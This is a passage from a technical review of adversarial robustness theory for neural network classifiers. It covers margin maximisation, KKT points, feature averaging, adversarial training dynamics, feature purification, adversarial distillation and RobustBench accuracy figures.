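- The distance to the boundary depends on the norm. The ℓ2 distance is also 1.25/√5, but the flip radius, which is the ℓ∞ distance, is 1.25/3, or 0.417.

For any linear classifier without a bias, the normalised margin equals the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, so maximising one maximises the other. The flip radius instead divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights, so different weights can maximise it. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) shows this with a dataset of two positive inputs, the one above and (0.5, 0.5). Adding their mirror images as negative inputs would change nothing. The table gives the smaller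 of the two inputs' distances for three choices of weights.

| Weights | ℓ2 distance | Flip radius |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| (1, 1) | 0.530 | 0.375 |

The weights (2, 1) give the largest possible ℓ2 distance, and the weights (1, 0) give the largest possible flip radius. The differences are small because there are only two coordinates. Suppose instead that a single positive input has one entry of 1 and 3,071 entries of 0.05. Weights proportional to the input give the largest normalised margin. They put the input at an ℓ2 distance of 2.95 but give it a flip radius of only 0.056. Using the first entry alone lowers the ℓ2 distance to 1 and raises the flip radius to 1.

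The weights (1, 1) instead maximise the smaller score when no single weight may exceed 1 in size, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the weights. Margin results for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, use this norm. They don't guarantee ℓ∞ robustness, because the norm measures the weights and not the change to the input. In this example, maximising the margin under this norm gives the classifier with the smallest flip radius of the three. Hölder's inequality pairs a limit on the largest weight with the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, which is the sum of all the absolute changes. Results for Muon, a newer optimiser, also concern a norm of the weights and not of the input change. They use the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector.

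### What gradient flow maximises

For nonlinear networks, the main result is the theorem about gradient flow on homogeneous ReLU networks mentioned earlier, which Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved. Once the loss is low enough, the weights not only grow without limit but also converge in direction. With labels y_i = ±1 and the logistic or exponential loss, the direction of the weight vector θ tends to a stationary point of this problem:

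minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i F(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training input x_i.

Finding the shortest weight vector with output margins of at least 1 is the same as finding the direction with the largest normalised margin.

The smallest margins matter because the loss is exponential. An input with output margin m has its contribution to the gradient scaled by e^(−m). If two inputs have margins of 3 and 4, the first input's factor is 2.7 times as large as the second's. If all scores become ten times larger, the ratio grows to about 22,000, and the second input hardly affects the weights any more.

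A stationary point here is one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a minimum under constraints. They require θ to satisfy the constraints and to be a weighted sum of the gradients of the output margins with respect to θ. Each gradient is multiplied by some λ_i ≥ 0, which must be zero for any input whose margin exceeds 1. A KKT point may not be even a local optimum, so the theorem does not guarantee that gradient flow finds the largest normalised margin.

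In a two-layer network whose score is the sum of terms v_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j), the conditions say that

w_j = v_j Σ λ_i y_i x_i and b_j = v_j Σ λ_i y_i,

where both sums run over the inputs that activate unit j. (An input exactly at the unit's threshold may count with any fraction between 0 and 1.) Each unit's weights are therefore a mixture of training inputs, and the same multipliers determine its bias.

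### One hundred inputs and three networks

Vardi and colleagues use a simple dataset to show how the normalised margin and robustness can conflict. With 100 coordinates, it has 100 inputs, and the i-th has a 10 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first fifty are positive and the rest negative. Their two networks both have one unit per input, with output weight +1 or −1 according to the label:

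- the first uses ReLU(0.2x_i − 1), which responds only when entry i exceeds 5;
- the second uses ReLU(0.1x_i), which responds to any positive entry.

For comparison, a third network has one unit per class. The positive unit computes ReLU(0.1(x_1 + … + x_50)), and the negative unit applies the same function to the other fifty entries.

All three networks give every training input an output margin of 1. A two-layer network is homogeneous of order 2, so the normalised margin is 1 divided by the squared length of the weight vector. The table uses the relative scaling of the two layers that minimises this length without changing the outputs.

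| Network | Normalised margin | ℓ2 distance | Flip radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per input, with threshold | 0.005 | 5 | 5 |
| One unit per input, no threshold | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| One unit per class | 0.35 | 1 | 0.10 |

(The distances are those at which the score reaches zero.)

Ranking the networks by normalised margin reverses their ranking by robustness. The threshold keeps ninety-nine units inactive near each input, but giving every unit a bias of −1 makes the weight vector much longer, which lowers the normalised margin. Merging fifty units into one shortens the vector, but the merged unit responds to fifty entries at once, so an attacker can change all fifty slightly and the effects add up.

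The KKT conditions also rule out the robust network directly. A unit that only x_i activates has weights v_jλ_iy_i x_i and bias v_jλ_iy_i. In this network v_j has the same sign as y_i, so the bias would have to be positive, but the threshold requires a negative bias. The third network satisfies the conditions if it has no biases.

### Nearly orthogonal training inputs

Vardi and colleagues prove that this conflict affects every KKT point on a family of datasets. Each dataset has m training inputs with Euclidean norm √d, so a typical entry has size about 1. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, and c the share of inputs in the smaller class.

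A robust network exists as long as the inner product of any two different inputs is at most κd for some constant κ below 1. The network has one unit per input, whose weight vector points in the direction of that input and whose bias is negative enough to keep the unit off at all the others. Its score keeps the correct sign under every ℓ2 perturbation of length up to (1 − κ)√d/4. No network can tolerate perturbations longer than a constant times √d, because the distances between inputs are also on the order of √d.

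The theorem about training needs a stricter condition, m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). Under it, every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network, whatever its width, is vulnerable to one perturbation,

z = η(y_1x_1 + … + y_mx_m), with η > 0,

whose length is at most a constant times √(d/m)/c. Subtracting z from any positive training input takes the score from 1 to −1 or below, and adding z does the reverse to any negative input. The perturbation depends on the training data but not on the network, which fits the observation that one perturbation can fool many inputs and many networks.

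The proof has three steps. The first is to show that every input has an output margin of exactly 1. If an input had a larger margin, its multiplier would be zero. Some other input would then need a multiplier so large to compensate that its own margin would exceed 1, which would violate the conditions.

If a unit has a positive output weight, its weights are a mixture of the training inputs, with positive coefficients on positive inputs and negative coefficients on negative ones. Because the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, each one in the mixture contributes at least d − mp, which is positive, so moving against the sum y_1x_1 + … + y_mx_m lowers the unit's input.

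The same move raises the input of every unit with a negative output weight. Some of these units may start below their thresholds, so the first part of the perturbation brings them all up to threshold. Each further step lowers the score. For orthogonal inputs, the coefficients of the roughly cm inputs in the smaller class must each be of order 1/d to give those inputs a margin of 1. A step of size η then lowers the score by about ηcm, so lowering it by 2 requires η to be about 2/(cm). Since the sum of the m signed inputs has length √(md), the perturbation has length about 2√(d/m)/c. Adding training inputs makes the attack shorter because their combined effect on the score grows in proportion to m, while the length of their sum grows only like √m.

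If the inputs are exactly orthogonal and m is proportional to d, the perturbation's length stays constant as d grows, while the robust network withstands perturbations of length of order √d. Random inputs are not exactly orthogonal, which limits m to about √d/log d and gives a perturbation of length d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the condition would typically allow fewer than ten random inputs. An extension allows larger datasets if the inputs with the smallest margin satisfy the condition by themselves, but this is hard to know beforehand.

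In experiments, the effect extends well beyond what the theorem covers. Vardi and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 units on random points with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions and with up to d^1.5 inputs. At least 92 per cent of the inputs had margins within 10 per cent of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all of these. Widths from 100 to 8,000 gave almost the same result. However, they raised the learning rate throughout training and stopped only when the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which is far beyond ordinary training. They also tested robustness only on training inputs.

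### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞ perturbations

These theorems measure perturbations by their ℓ2 length. A perturbation of length r has an ℓ∞ size between r/√d, when every entry changes by the same magnitude, and r, when only one entry changes. An attack of length r therefore needs an ℓ∞ budget of at most r, and often much less. But a network that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of length up to R is only guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to R/√d.

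For random inputs, the contrast between the two kinds of network also holds under ℓ∞ attacks. The attack on the non-robust network is a sum of many dense inputs, so it is spread almost evenly across coordinates. With d = 3,072, its ℓ∞ size is typically about 0.07 times its ℓ2 length, close to the minimum of 0.018. As the dimension and the number of inputs grow, the ℓ∞ budget this attack needs shrinks roughly like 1/√m, apart from a logarithmic factor. The robust network's ℓ2 guarantee of (1 − κ)√d/4 becomes an ℓ∞ budget of (1 − κ)/4, which doesn't shrink. If the sum of signed inputs had one dominant entry, the ℓ2 theorem would imply much less about ℓ∞ attacks.

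### Clustered data

Real datasets contain many similar images, so their inputs are not all nearly orthogonal. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) therefore require near-orthogonality only between cluster centres. Each input is one of k centres of length √d plus normal noise, with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in every coordinate. All inputs from a cluster share a label, and the inner products between different centres must be small compared with d/k.

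If the training set has at least k(ln d)² inputs and d is large enough, every KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But the network at each KKT point also fails on nearly all new inputs under a single perturbation, which is proportional to the sum of the signed centres and has length of order √(d/k)/c, where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class. A network with one unit per cluster and a negative bias in each unit would withstand perturbations of length √d/8. Unlike the theorem for nearly orthogonal inputs, this result covers test data and allows far more training inputs than dimensions.

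Frei and colleagues explain the size of the attack with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the signed centres divided by d. This classifier gives each centre a margin of about 1, but its weight vector has length √(k/d), so the boundary is only about √(d/k) away from each centre. ReLU networks at KKT points are not linear, but they too respond to perturbations along all k centres. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training input withstands larger perturbations, of order √d.

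The harm grows slowly with the number of clusters. For ten orthogonal clusters, the linear classifier's boundary is √(d/10) from the cluster centres, compared with √(d/2) for a boundary halfway between opposite centres, so its margin is about 2.2 times smaller. The theorem's conditions are also demanding. With σ = 1, even two orthogonal clusters need about 1.4 million coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates and the much smaller noise σ = 1/√d, the theorem allows nine orthogonal clusters. The constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, but the theorem does not directly cover any common image dataset.

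### Feature averaging

A KKT point describes the limit of infinitely long training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows gradient descent for a finite number of steps on a similar problem. (Binghui Li also co-wrote the patch-model paper.) The centres are exactly orthogonal, the noise has σ = 1, and training starts from very small weights and changes only the first layer.

They prove that all units with a positive output weight end up with nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of the positive cluster centres, and that units with a negative output weight do the same with the negative centres. They call this feature averaging. The result is the third network in the table above, with many copies of each unit. Its clean accuracy is almost perfect, but its robust accuracy is almost zero for ℓ2 perturbations of order √(d/k).

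The theorem requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that would be ten billion dimensions if the hidden constant were 1. The paper's simulation shows the same averaging after 100 steps with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, so the effect probably occurs in far fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

Training on labels that identify the cluster rather than just the class can prevent averaging, because gradient descent then aligns each unit with a single centre. Summing the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. Cluster labels alone do not guarantee this robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts the clusters with vanishing loss, but its units still include the average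 of their class, and it fails under perturbations of order √(d/k). Gradient descent reaches the averaged solution when trained on class labels and the separated solution when trained on cluster labels.

To look for averaging in images, researchers merged the first five CIFAR-10 classes into one class and the other five into another. They replaced the last layer of a pre-trained ResNet-18 with a small two-layer network and trained only that network. When they trained it on the two merged labels, its weights pointed about equally towards the average feature vectors of all five original classes in their merged class. When they used the original ten labels, each group of weights pointed mainly towards one class. This shows averaging among features that the pre-trained ResNet had already separated, not among pixels.

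Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either two or ten labels, and tested them all on the two-class task. The networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under ℓ2 attacks, which fits the theory. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was also trained with all ten labels, and its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is zero, so separating the classes is evidently not enough at that budget. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks may also average many small local features within a class, which labels for whole images could not prevent.

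### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had already conjectured that ReLU networks average, and they propose to change the activation instead of the labels. Their units compute

v_j ReLU(w_j·x)^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1),

which is an ordinary ReLU unit when p = 1. Dividing by the length of the weights keeps the network homogeneous of order 2 for every p.

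The power p changes which way units turn early in training, while the weights are tiny and all scores are near zero. At that stage, a unit with a positive output weight turns towards a sum of the signed inputs that activate it, in which each input has weight

p · cos^(p−1)(angle between the input and w_j).

Suppose two positive cluster centres have cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with a unit's weights. When p is 1, both pull equally, and the unit turns towards their average. When p is 3, the nearer centre pulls four times as strongly, so the unit tends to turn towards it and the difference between the two cosines grows.

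Min and Vidal scale their data so that the k orthogonal centres have length 1. With little noise, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1/√k is enough to fool a classifier that averages the centres. A classifier with one unit per centre and p of at least 2 withstands perturbations of length up to almost √2/2, which is half the distance between two centres. When k is 10, these lengths are 0.32 and 0.71.

Min and Vidal conjectured that training reaches these classifiers, but proved results only about how the units turn early in training, for training data that consist of the exact centres. In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, units learned the class averages at p = 1 and the individual centres at p = 3. Li and colleagues later proved the p = 1 half of the conjecture in their setting, where the second layer stays fixed. For the changed activation, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026),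 in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, credit Min and Vidal with a 2025 proof that gradient flow finds the robust solution.

Cubing the responses still helps under ℓ∞ perturbations, though less than a threshold does. In the example with 100 inputs, a network with one unit per input, p = 3 and no bias has a flip radius of 2.1, compared with 0.10 for the averaged network and 5 for the network with thresholds. Cubing makes small responses much smaller relative to large ones, so fifty small changes add up to little, but with a large enough perturbation budget their sum still outweighs the response for the correct class.

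Some evidence for ℓ∞ robustness comes from images too. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones and found that robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack rose with p. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than with an ordinary ReLU. However, the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. The networks were also more robust when trained to recognise the ten digits separately, a task without the hidden subclasses that the theory assumes.

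### When the limit is robust but slow to reach

Even if gradient descent converges to a robust network, it may take a very long time. Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with two ReLU units and two training inputs, −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both inputs. (In one dimension, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are the same.) Gradient descent approaches this boundary from almost every starting point where the training loss is already low enough, but the learned boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

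The network's score is ReLU(w_1x + b_1) − ReLU(w_2x + b_2), so the boundary is eventually at

(b_2 − b_1) / (w_1 − w_2).

During training, the numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero, so the boundary moves towards 0 only because the denominator grows. The gradient of the exponential loss shrinks as the scores grow, so the denominator grows only as ln t.

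In one example, the weights start at 2.85 and −0.25, the biases start at zero and the step size is 0.3. The boundary starts at 0, but the units grow at different speeds, and after about 100 steps the distance to the boundary has fallen from 1 to 0.79. It recovers to about 0.91 after a million steps and 0.95 after a trillion. The last few per cent are practically out of reach, as Smorodinsky and colleagues stress, but the network has most of its robustness early on. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because a larger network can contain this one, but they prove nothing about larger networks.

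### Training against ℓ∞ attacks

The limit itself changes if the training loss includes the attack. For a linear classifier, subtracting the worst-case change ε‖w‖₁ from each output margin gives the adversarial logistic loss, the sum of

log(1 + e^(−y_i w·x_i + ε‖w‖₁))

over the training inputs. Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the robust maximum-margin classifier, for any constant step size. This is the classifier with the largest ℓ2 distance between its boundary and the perturbed inputs. The result assumes that a linear classifier can still separate the classes after every perturbation within the budget. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues in 2020 needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension.

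On the two inputs (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), standard training drives the weights towards the direction (2, 1), which has a flip radius of 0.417. Adversarial training subtracts the budget from each entry of the nearer input, much like soft-thresholding. A budget of 0.1 gives weights proportional to (0.4, 0.15) and a flip radius of 0.432. A budget of 0.25 removes the second weight and gives a flip radius of 0.5, the largest possible. Training against a small ℓ∞ budget therefore does not always find the classifier with the largest flip radius, because the objective still maximises an ℓ2 distance, now from the perturbed inputs.

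Here too, the direction converges slowly to its limit, at a rate of ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps. This expression is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice show on this dataset, with a budget of 0.25, that the rate cannot be improved.

The adversarial loss can also fall slowly. For any budget ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. The dataset is a single input with one entry of 2 and 16T⁴ entries of 1/(4T²), which are all far smaller than the budget. The robust classifier gives these weak entries no weight, but gradient descent keeps overshooting zero, and every nonzero weight adds to ε‖w‖₁. Together these additions cancel the gain from the strong entry. With T = 1,000, the input would need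 16 trillion numbers, so the example shows the worst case rather than what to expect from images.

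## Which features ordinary and adversarial training learn

The two hand-built networks show only that both a fragile and a robust solution exist for the patch data. Li and Li also prove that gradient descent from random starting weights learns the non-robust features v under standard training and the robust features u under adversarial training. They chose a nonlinear network partly because standard training already produces a robust classifier in some linear models, which doesn't match what happens in practice.

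### A race between two features

Theorem 4.3 concerns standard training on poly(d) inputs. If d is large enough, then after a number of steps polynomial in d the network has, with high probability, these properties:

- It classifies every training input correctly.
- It misclassifies a new clean input with probability o(1).
- Its error rate on new inputs is still o(1) after someone erases the robust features from them.
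- It misclassifies a new input with probability 1 − o(1) under the attack from the proof of Proposition 3.1.

That attack does not depend on the trained weights, so it works against any network trained this way. Li and Li suggest that this could help explain why attacks transfer between networks.

The proof splits each filter of class i into A·u_i + B·v_i plus a small remainder, and follows A and B separately. In one step of gradient descent, A grows by

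(η/k) × (1 − p_i) × the sum of α_p ReLU′(α_p A) over the robust patches,

averaged over the inputs of class i. Here η is the step size, p_i is the softmax probability of the correct class, and ReLU′ is the slope of the smoothed ReLU. B grows by the same expression with β_p in place of α_p and the non-robust patches in place of the robust ones.

The starting weights are so small that every response z lies below the threshold ϱ, where the slope is z²/ϱ². A therefore grows at a rate proportional to A² Σα_p³, and B at a rate proportional to B² Σβ_p³. Li and Li's simulation has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1, so Σα_p³ is 8 and Σβ_p³ is 15.

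That is less than a factor of two, but each weight grows in proportion to its own square, so the gap soon becomes very large. The table applies the two equations with the simulation's step size of 0.1, two classes and ϱ = 1. Both weights start at 0.025, about the largest of a hundred random starting values with standard deviation 0.01. The calculation ignores noise and keeps 1 − p_i at its initial value of one half.

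| Step | Weight A on u | Weight B on v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| 80 | 0.041 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.29 |

u wins this race only if its largest starting weight is almost twice (15/8 times) that of v. With a hundred filters per class, this happens in well under 1 per cent of random starts.

Once a filter's response to v passes ϱ, its B grows at a steady rate, and the score of the correct class soon reaches the order of log d. The factor 1 − p_i then slows B's growth. When the score is c·log d, this factor is at most of order 1/d^c, so each further gain of log d takes about d times as many steps as the one before. B therefore stays of order log d over any polynomial number of steps. The growth of A contains the same factor, so A stays near its starting size of about 1/√d. The network stops learning once it classifies the training data with confidence,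 when it has hardly begun to learn u.

Li and Li also show that the filters pick up very little of the noise in the training patches. The network's clean accuracy therefore comes from v and carries over to new inputs.

How much this explains depends on the density condition, which Li and Li assume. If the robust patch in the simulation had a strength of 2.5 instead of 2, the sums would be 15.6 for u and 15 for v, and the random start would determine which feature the network learned. At a strength of 4, it would nearly always learn u. So the theorem shows that standard training learns the feature with the larger sum of cubes, not that it prefers fragile features as such. In Li and Li's data, v has the larger sum.

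The cubes come from the smoothed ReLU. With a plain ReLU, which has a slope of 1 for every positive response, A and B would grow at constant rates in the ratio of the plain sums, 2 to 15. The network would then learn both features and rely mostly on v, instead of leaving u almost unlearned.

### How an attack changes the race

In Li and Li's version of adversarial training, the attack takes a single gradient step of size η̃ that lowers the score of the correct class, then cuts back any entry of the change that exceeds the budget ε. They leave for future work attacks that take many small steps, such as the one Mądry and colleagues used.

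Theorem 4.4 states that, for large enough d and after polynomially many steps, the network classifies every training input correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It does the same on new inputs with probability 1 − o(1), and it also classifies them correctly when their non-robust features are erased. The proof of robustness has the gap described earlier, so the theorem's claim about which feature the network learns is better supported than its claim about how large a perturbation the network withstands.

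The attack enters the growth equations by weakening the features. If it lowers the coordinate of u_y in a robust patch by a, and the coordinate of v_y in a non-robust patch by b, the two sums become

the sum of (α_p − a)³, and the sum of (β_p − b)³.

At first both a and b are close to zero. The attack follows the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and this gradient is tiny while the weights are tiny. So in the first phase v outgrows u, much as in standard training.

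b is proportional to η̃ times the sum of B³ over the filters, so the attack on v gets stronger as the network learns v. Since the budget exceeds β, b can eventually reach β. The non-robust patches then contain no signal, and B stops growing. With the simulation's η̃ of 1,000, this happens when the largest B is about 0.1, according to the formula.

In the second phase only u still grows, because the attack can never reduce its strength below α − ε. By the end of training A is of order log d, while B is close to zero. (Li and Li bound B by about 1/η̃. Their own stopping condition concerns the cube of B, which suggests a size closer to 1/η̃^(1/3), but both go to zero as d grows.)

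In the theorem, α is much larger than ε, so the attack hardly slows u down. In the simulation, α is 2 and ε is 1.2, so a full-strength attack leaves 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, whose cube is only 6 per cent of the cube of 2.

A budget far below β can change which feature wins. Suppose the attack always uses its full budget, as the fast gradient sign method does. With the simulation's strengths, the two sums are (2 − ε)³ and 15(1 − ε)³, which are equal when ε is about 0.32. Any larger budget favours u, even one that removes only a third of v's signal. Soft-thresholding favours strong coordinates over weak ones in a similar way.

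### The simulation

Li and Li ran ordinary and adversarial training for 1,000 epochs on 100 inputs. Each input patch had 100 numbers, and the network had 100 filters per class. They tracked the largest weight that any filter of a class gave to each feature, and measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent.

Under standard training, the weight on v dominated throughout. Under adversarial training, the network first learned mainly v and reached perfect clean accuracy, while its robust accuracy stayed at zero. Near epoch 150, the attack began to limit the learning of v, and the weight on u and the robust accuracy started to rise. No classifier can withstand a budget of 1.2 on these data, so the curves are evidence of which feature the network learns, but not of how robust the final network is.

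The order of events fits the growth equations, which predict that v starts growing rapidly after about 100 steps. The run is a weaker test of the theory than it may seem, because Li and Li drew the data from the model they had analysed. It does confirm that the approximations in the proof work at d = 100, where the asymptotic results give no guarantee.

### Feature purification

In the patch model, the fragile signal is a separate feature of the data that training may or may not use. Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier theory, in *Feature Purification* (2020), doesn't assume such features. They argue that standard training learns mostly sound features but mixes a small, fragile component into every neuron.

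The data follow a sparse coding model, a common model for images and sound. An input is x = Mz plus noise, where the columns of M are d orthogonal unit vectors and z gives the amount of each vector in the input. Only about s of the d entries of z are nonzero, with s somewhat below √d, and a typical nonzero entry has size 1/√s. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights of about equal size.

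Suppose d is 10,000, s is 50 and all the weights in that sum are 1 or −1. An input then contains 50 words with a strength of about 0.14 each, and has an ℓ2 length of about 1. Without noise, a linear classifier that uses the true weights makes no mistakes, and its score typically has a magnitude of about 1. But an attacker can change the score by 1 by shifting the input by 0.0001 along each of the 10,000 words, always in the harmful direction. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.01, and it changes each word by less than a thousandth of the strength of an active one.

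A neuron that detects a few words and returns zero for faint responses would not react to this attack. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, simple models are fragile here because they can't zero out faint signals. They prove that no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial achieves meaningful robust accuracy on these data, regardless of training. The same is true of the neural tangent kernel, a simplified version of the network whose features stay fixed during training. All of these models can still reach high clean accuracy.

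A two-layer ReLU network can be robust, but standard training does not make it so. At every step, gradient descent adds a direction that correlates with the labels on average over the training data. This direction contains a little of every word, and it accumulates in each neuron as what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. The mixture does little harm on clean inputs. In the example, a clean input typically produces a response of about 0.01 from a mixture of length 1 with equal weight on all 10,000 words, because the input contains only 50 of those words. A perturbation a tenth as long as the input, pointing along the mixture, produces a response of 0.1.

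Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training gives the network near-perfect clean accuracy but near-zero robust accuracy. Robust accuracy stays near zero even with unlimited training data, weight decay or more than polynomially many training steps. Because the mixture depends on the data and not on the random initialization, independently trained networks learn similar mixtures, and adversarial examples transfer between the networks. Adversarial training with a one-step attack then removes the mixtures and leaves the rest of each neuron almost unchanged. The resulting network has near-perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation of the size that previously caused it to fail.

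The two theories differ on what adversarial training does to a neuron. In the patch model, a filter that has learned v is at right angles to one that has learned u, whereas in the sparse coding model, adversarial training barely changes the direction of a neuron's weights. The dense mixture is closer to the feature averaging described earlier, but it makes up only a small part of each neuron.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Training with ℓ2 perturbations raised the ResNet's robust accuracy from 0 to more than 42 per cent and lowered its clean accuracy from above 80 per cent to above 65. For most neurons, the cosine between the weights before and after adversarial training was about 0.8 or more, whereas the cosine with the neuron's own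 random starting weights was below about 0.2.

This looks more like purification than a switch from one feature to another, but the comparison favours that reading. Allen-Zhu and Li started adversarial training from the weights that standard training had produced, which tends to keep the two sets of weights close, whereas Li and Li's theorem starts from random weights. Also, at a cosine of 0.8, 36 per cent of the new vector's squared length is orthogonal to the old vector, so the change can still be substantial.

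### Why robust teachers can fail

Theorem 4.4 assumes that the network can represent u. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) studies networks that can represent only some of the robust features. In adversarial distillation, a small network (the student) trains on attacked inputs to match the class probabilities of a robust network (the teacher) instead of the true labels. One aim is to prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data peaks during adversarial training and then declines while robust accuracy on the training data keeps rising. The results are inconsistent, and a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student.

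Lee and Chung looked for training images that a given architecture never learns to classify robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at the epoch where its robust accuracy peaked. All 60 MobileNet-V2 networks failed on the same 8,979 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The number was 5,217 for the larger ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, the largest of the four. Larger networks learn many of the images that smaller ones do not, so corruption or mislabelling alone does not explain the failures.

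Capacity is only part of the explanation. Among the WideResNet-34-10 networks, the number of images that networks from all ten seeds failed on ranged from 2,579 with one teacher to 9,682 with another.

The theoretical model also uses patches. In each training input, one patch holds a strong, robust feature and the others hold only noise. Most inputs contain a feature that the student can learn. The rest contain a second feature that the student cannot learn, because the model forces the student's weights to be orthogonal to it. Both teachers are robust and confident on the learnable inputs. On the unlearnable ones, the "good" teacher gives each of the two classes a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher, which can use the second feature, is confident and correct.

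The training loss shows why this matters. Let q be the teacher's probability for the true class, and z the student's score in favour of that class. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to z is

σ(z) − q, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When an input contains no signal that the student can detect, its score z starts near 0, where σ(z) is 0.5. If the target q is also 0.5, the slope of the loss is zero and the student learns nothing from the input. If q is 0.99, training raises the score until it reaches 4.6. The student can raise its score only by using the noise in the other patches, so it memorises that noise. Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to q = 1, for which the loss keeps falling as the score rises, so training keeps raising the score without limit.

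Lee and Chung prove that a confident teacher leads the student to memorise so much noise that it eventually outweighs the robust feature the student learned. With the undecided teacher, the student relies on the learnable feature and stays robust. In their image experiments, the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable examples (how evenly it spreads its probabilities) was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. These results give a practical rule for choosing a teacher and explain why the teacher's own robust accuracy is a poor guide.

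The theorem covers a much milder case than the experiments. It allows at most a small multiple of log d unlearnable inputs in the training set, where log d is about 8 for an image with 3,072 numbers. The CIFAR-10 networks each had more than a thousand. Lee and Chung also assume that the student can't learn these inputs, instead of deriving this from the student's size. In their model, the attack during training changes only the patch with the signal. They defend this choice by arguing that a failure in such an easy setting must come from the teacher.

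### What ℓ∞ robustness costs at present

Adversarial training doesn't reduce clean accuracy on the patch data, but it clearly does on photographs, where it also leaves networks far from completely robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this reduction for 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard by comparing their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks. The table gives averages for the three ℓ∞ rankings, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The last column compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture.

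| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The matches are exact for all the ImageNet models but for fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 ones. For the others, Bunzel used the closest architecture with a published accuracy. With only exact matches, the accuracy loss rises slightly on CIFAR-10, to 7.92 points, and falls on CIFAR-100, to 13.96 points, based on only ten models. Many of the robust CIFAR models also trained on additional real or synthetic images. Ordinary networks might well be more accurate if they trained on the same images, so the true accuracy loss from adversarial training could be larger.

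The best models do better than these averages. The current leader for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, correctly labels 93.68 per cent of clean images and 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255. The corresponding figures for the original network of Mądry and colleagues are 87.14 and 44.04 per cent. Bunzel ranks another 2024 model first, the defence mentioned earlier whose robust accuracy fell to 73.10 per cent under further attacks.

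Much of the progress since Mądry and colleagues seems to come from additional data. The top model on the leaderboard trained on 300 million synthetic images. Among models for which the leaderboard lists no extra images, the highest robust accuracy is 58.09 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 86.10 per cent. The top model is also a much larger network, so data alone does not explain the difference.

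The size of the remaining loss in clean accuracy depends on the comparison. The leading model's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the unprotected network on the same leaderboard, but that network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The leading model is 5.8 points below the 99.50 per cent reached by the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey.

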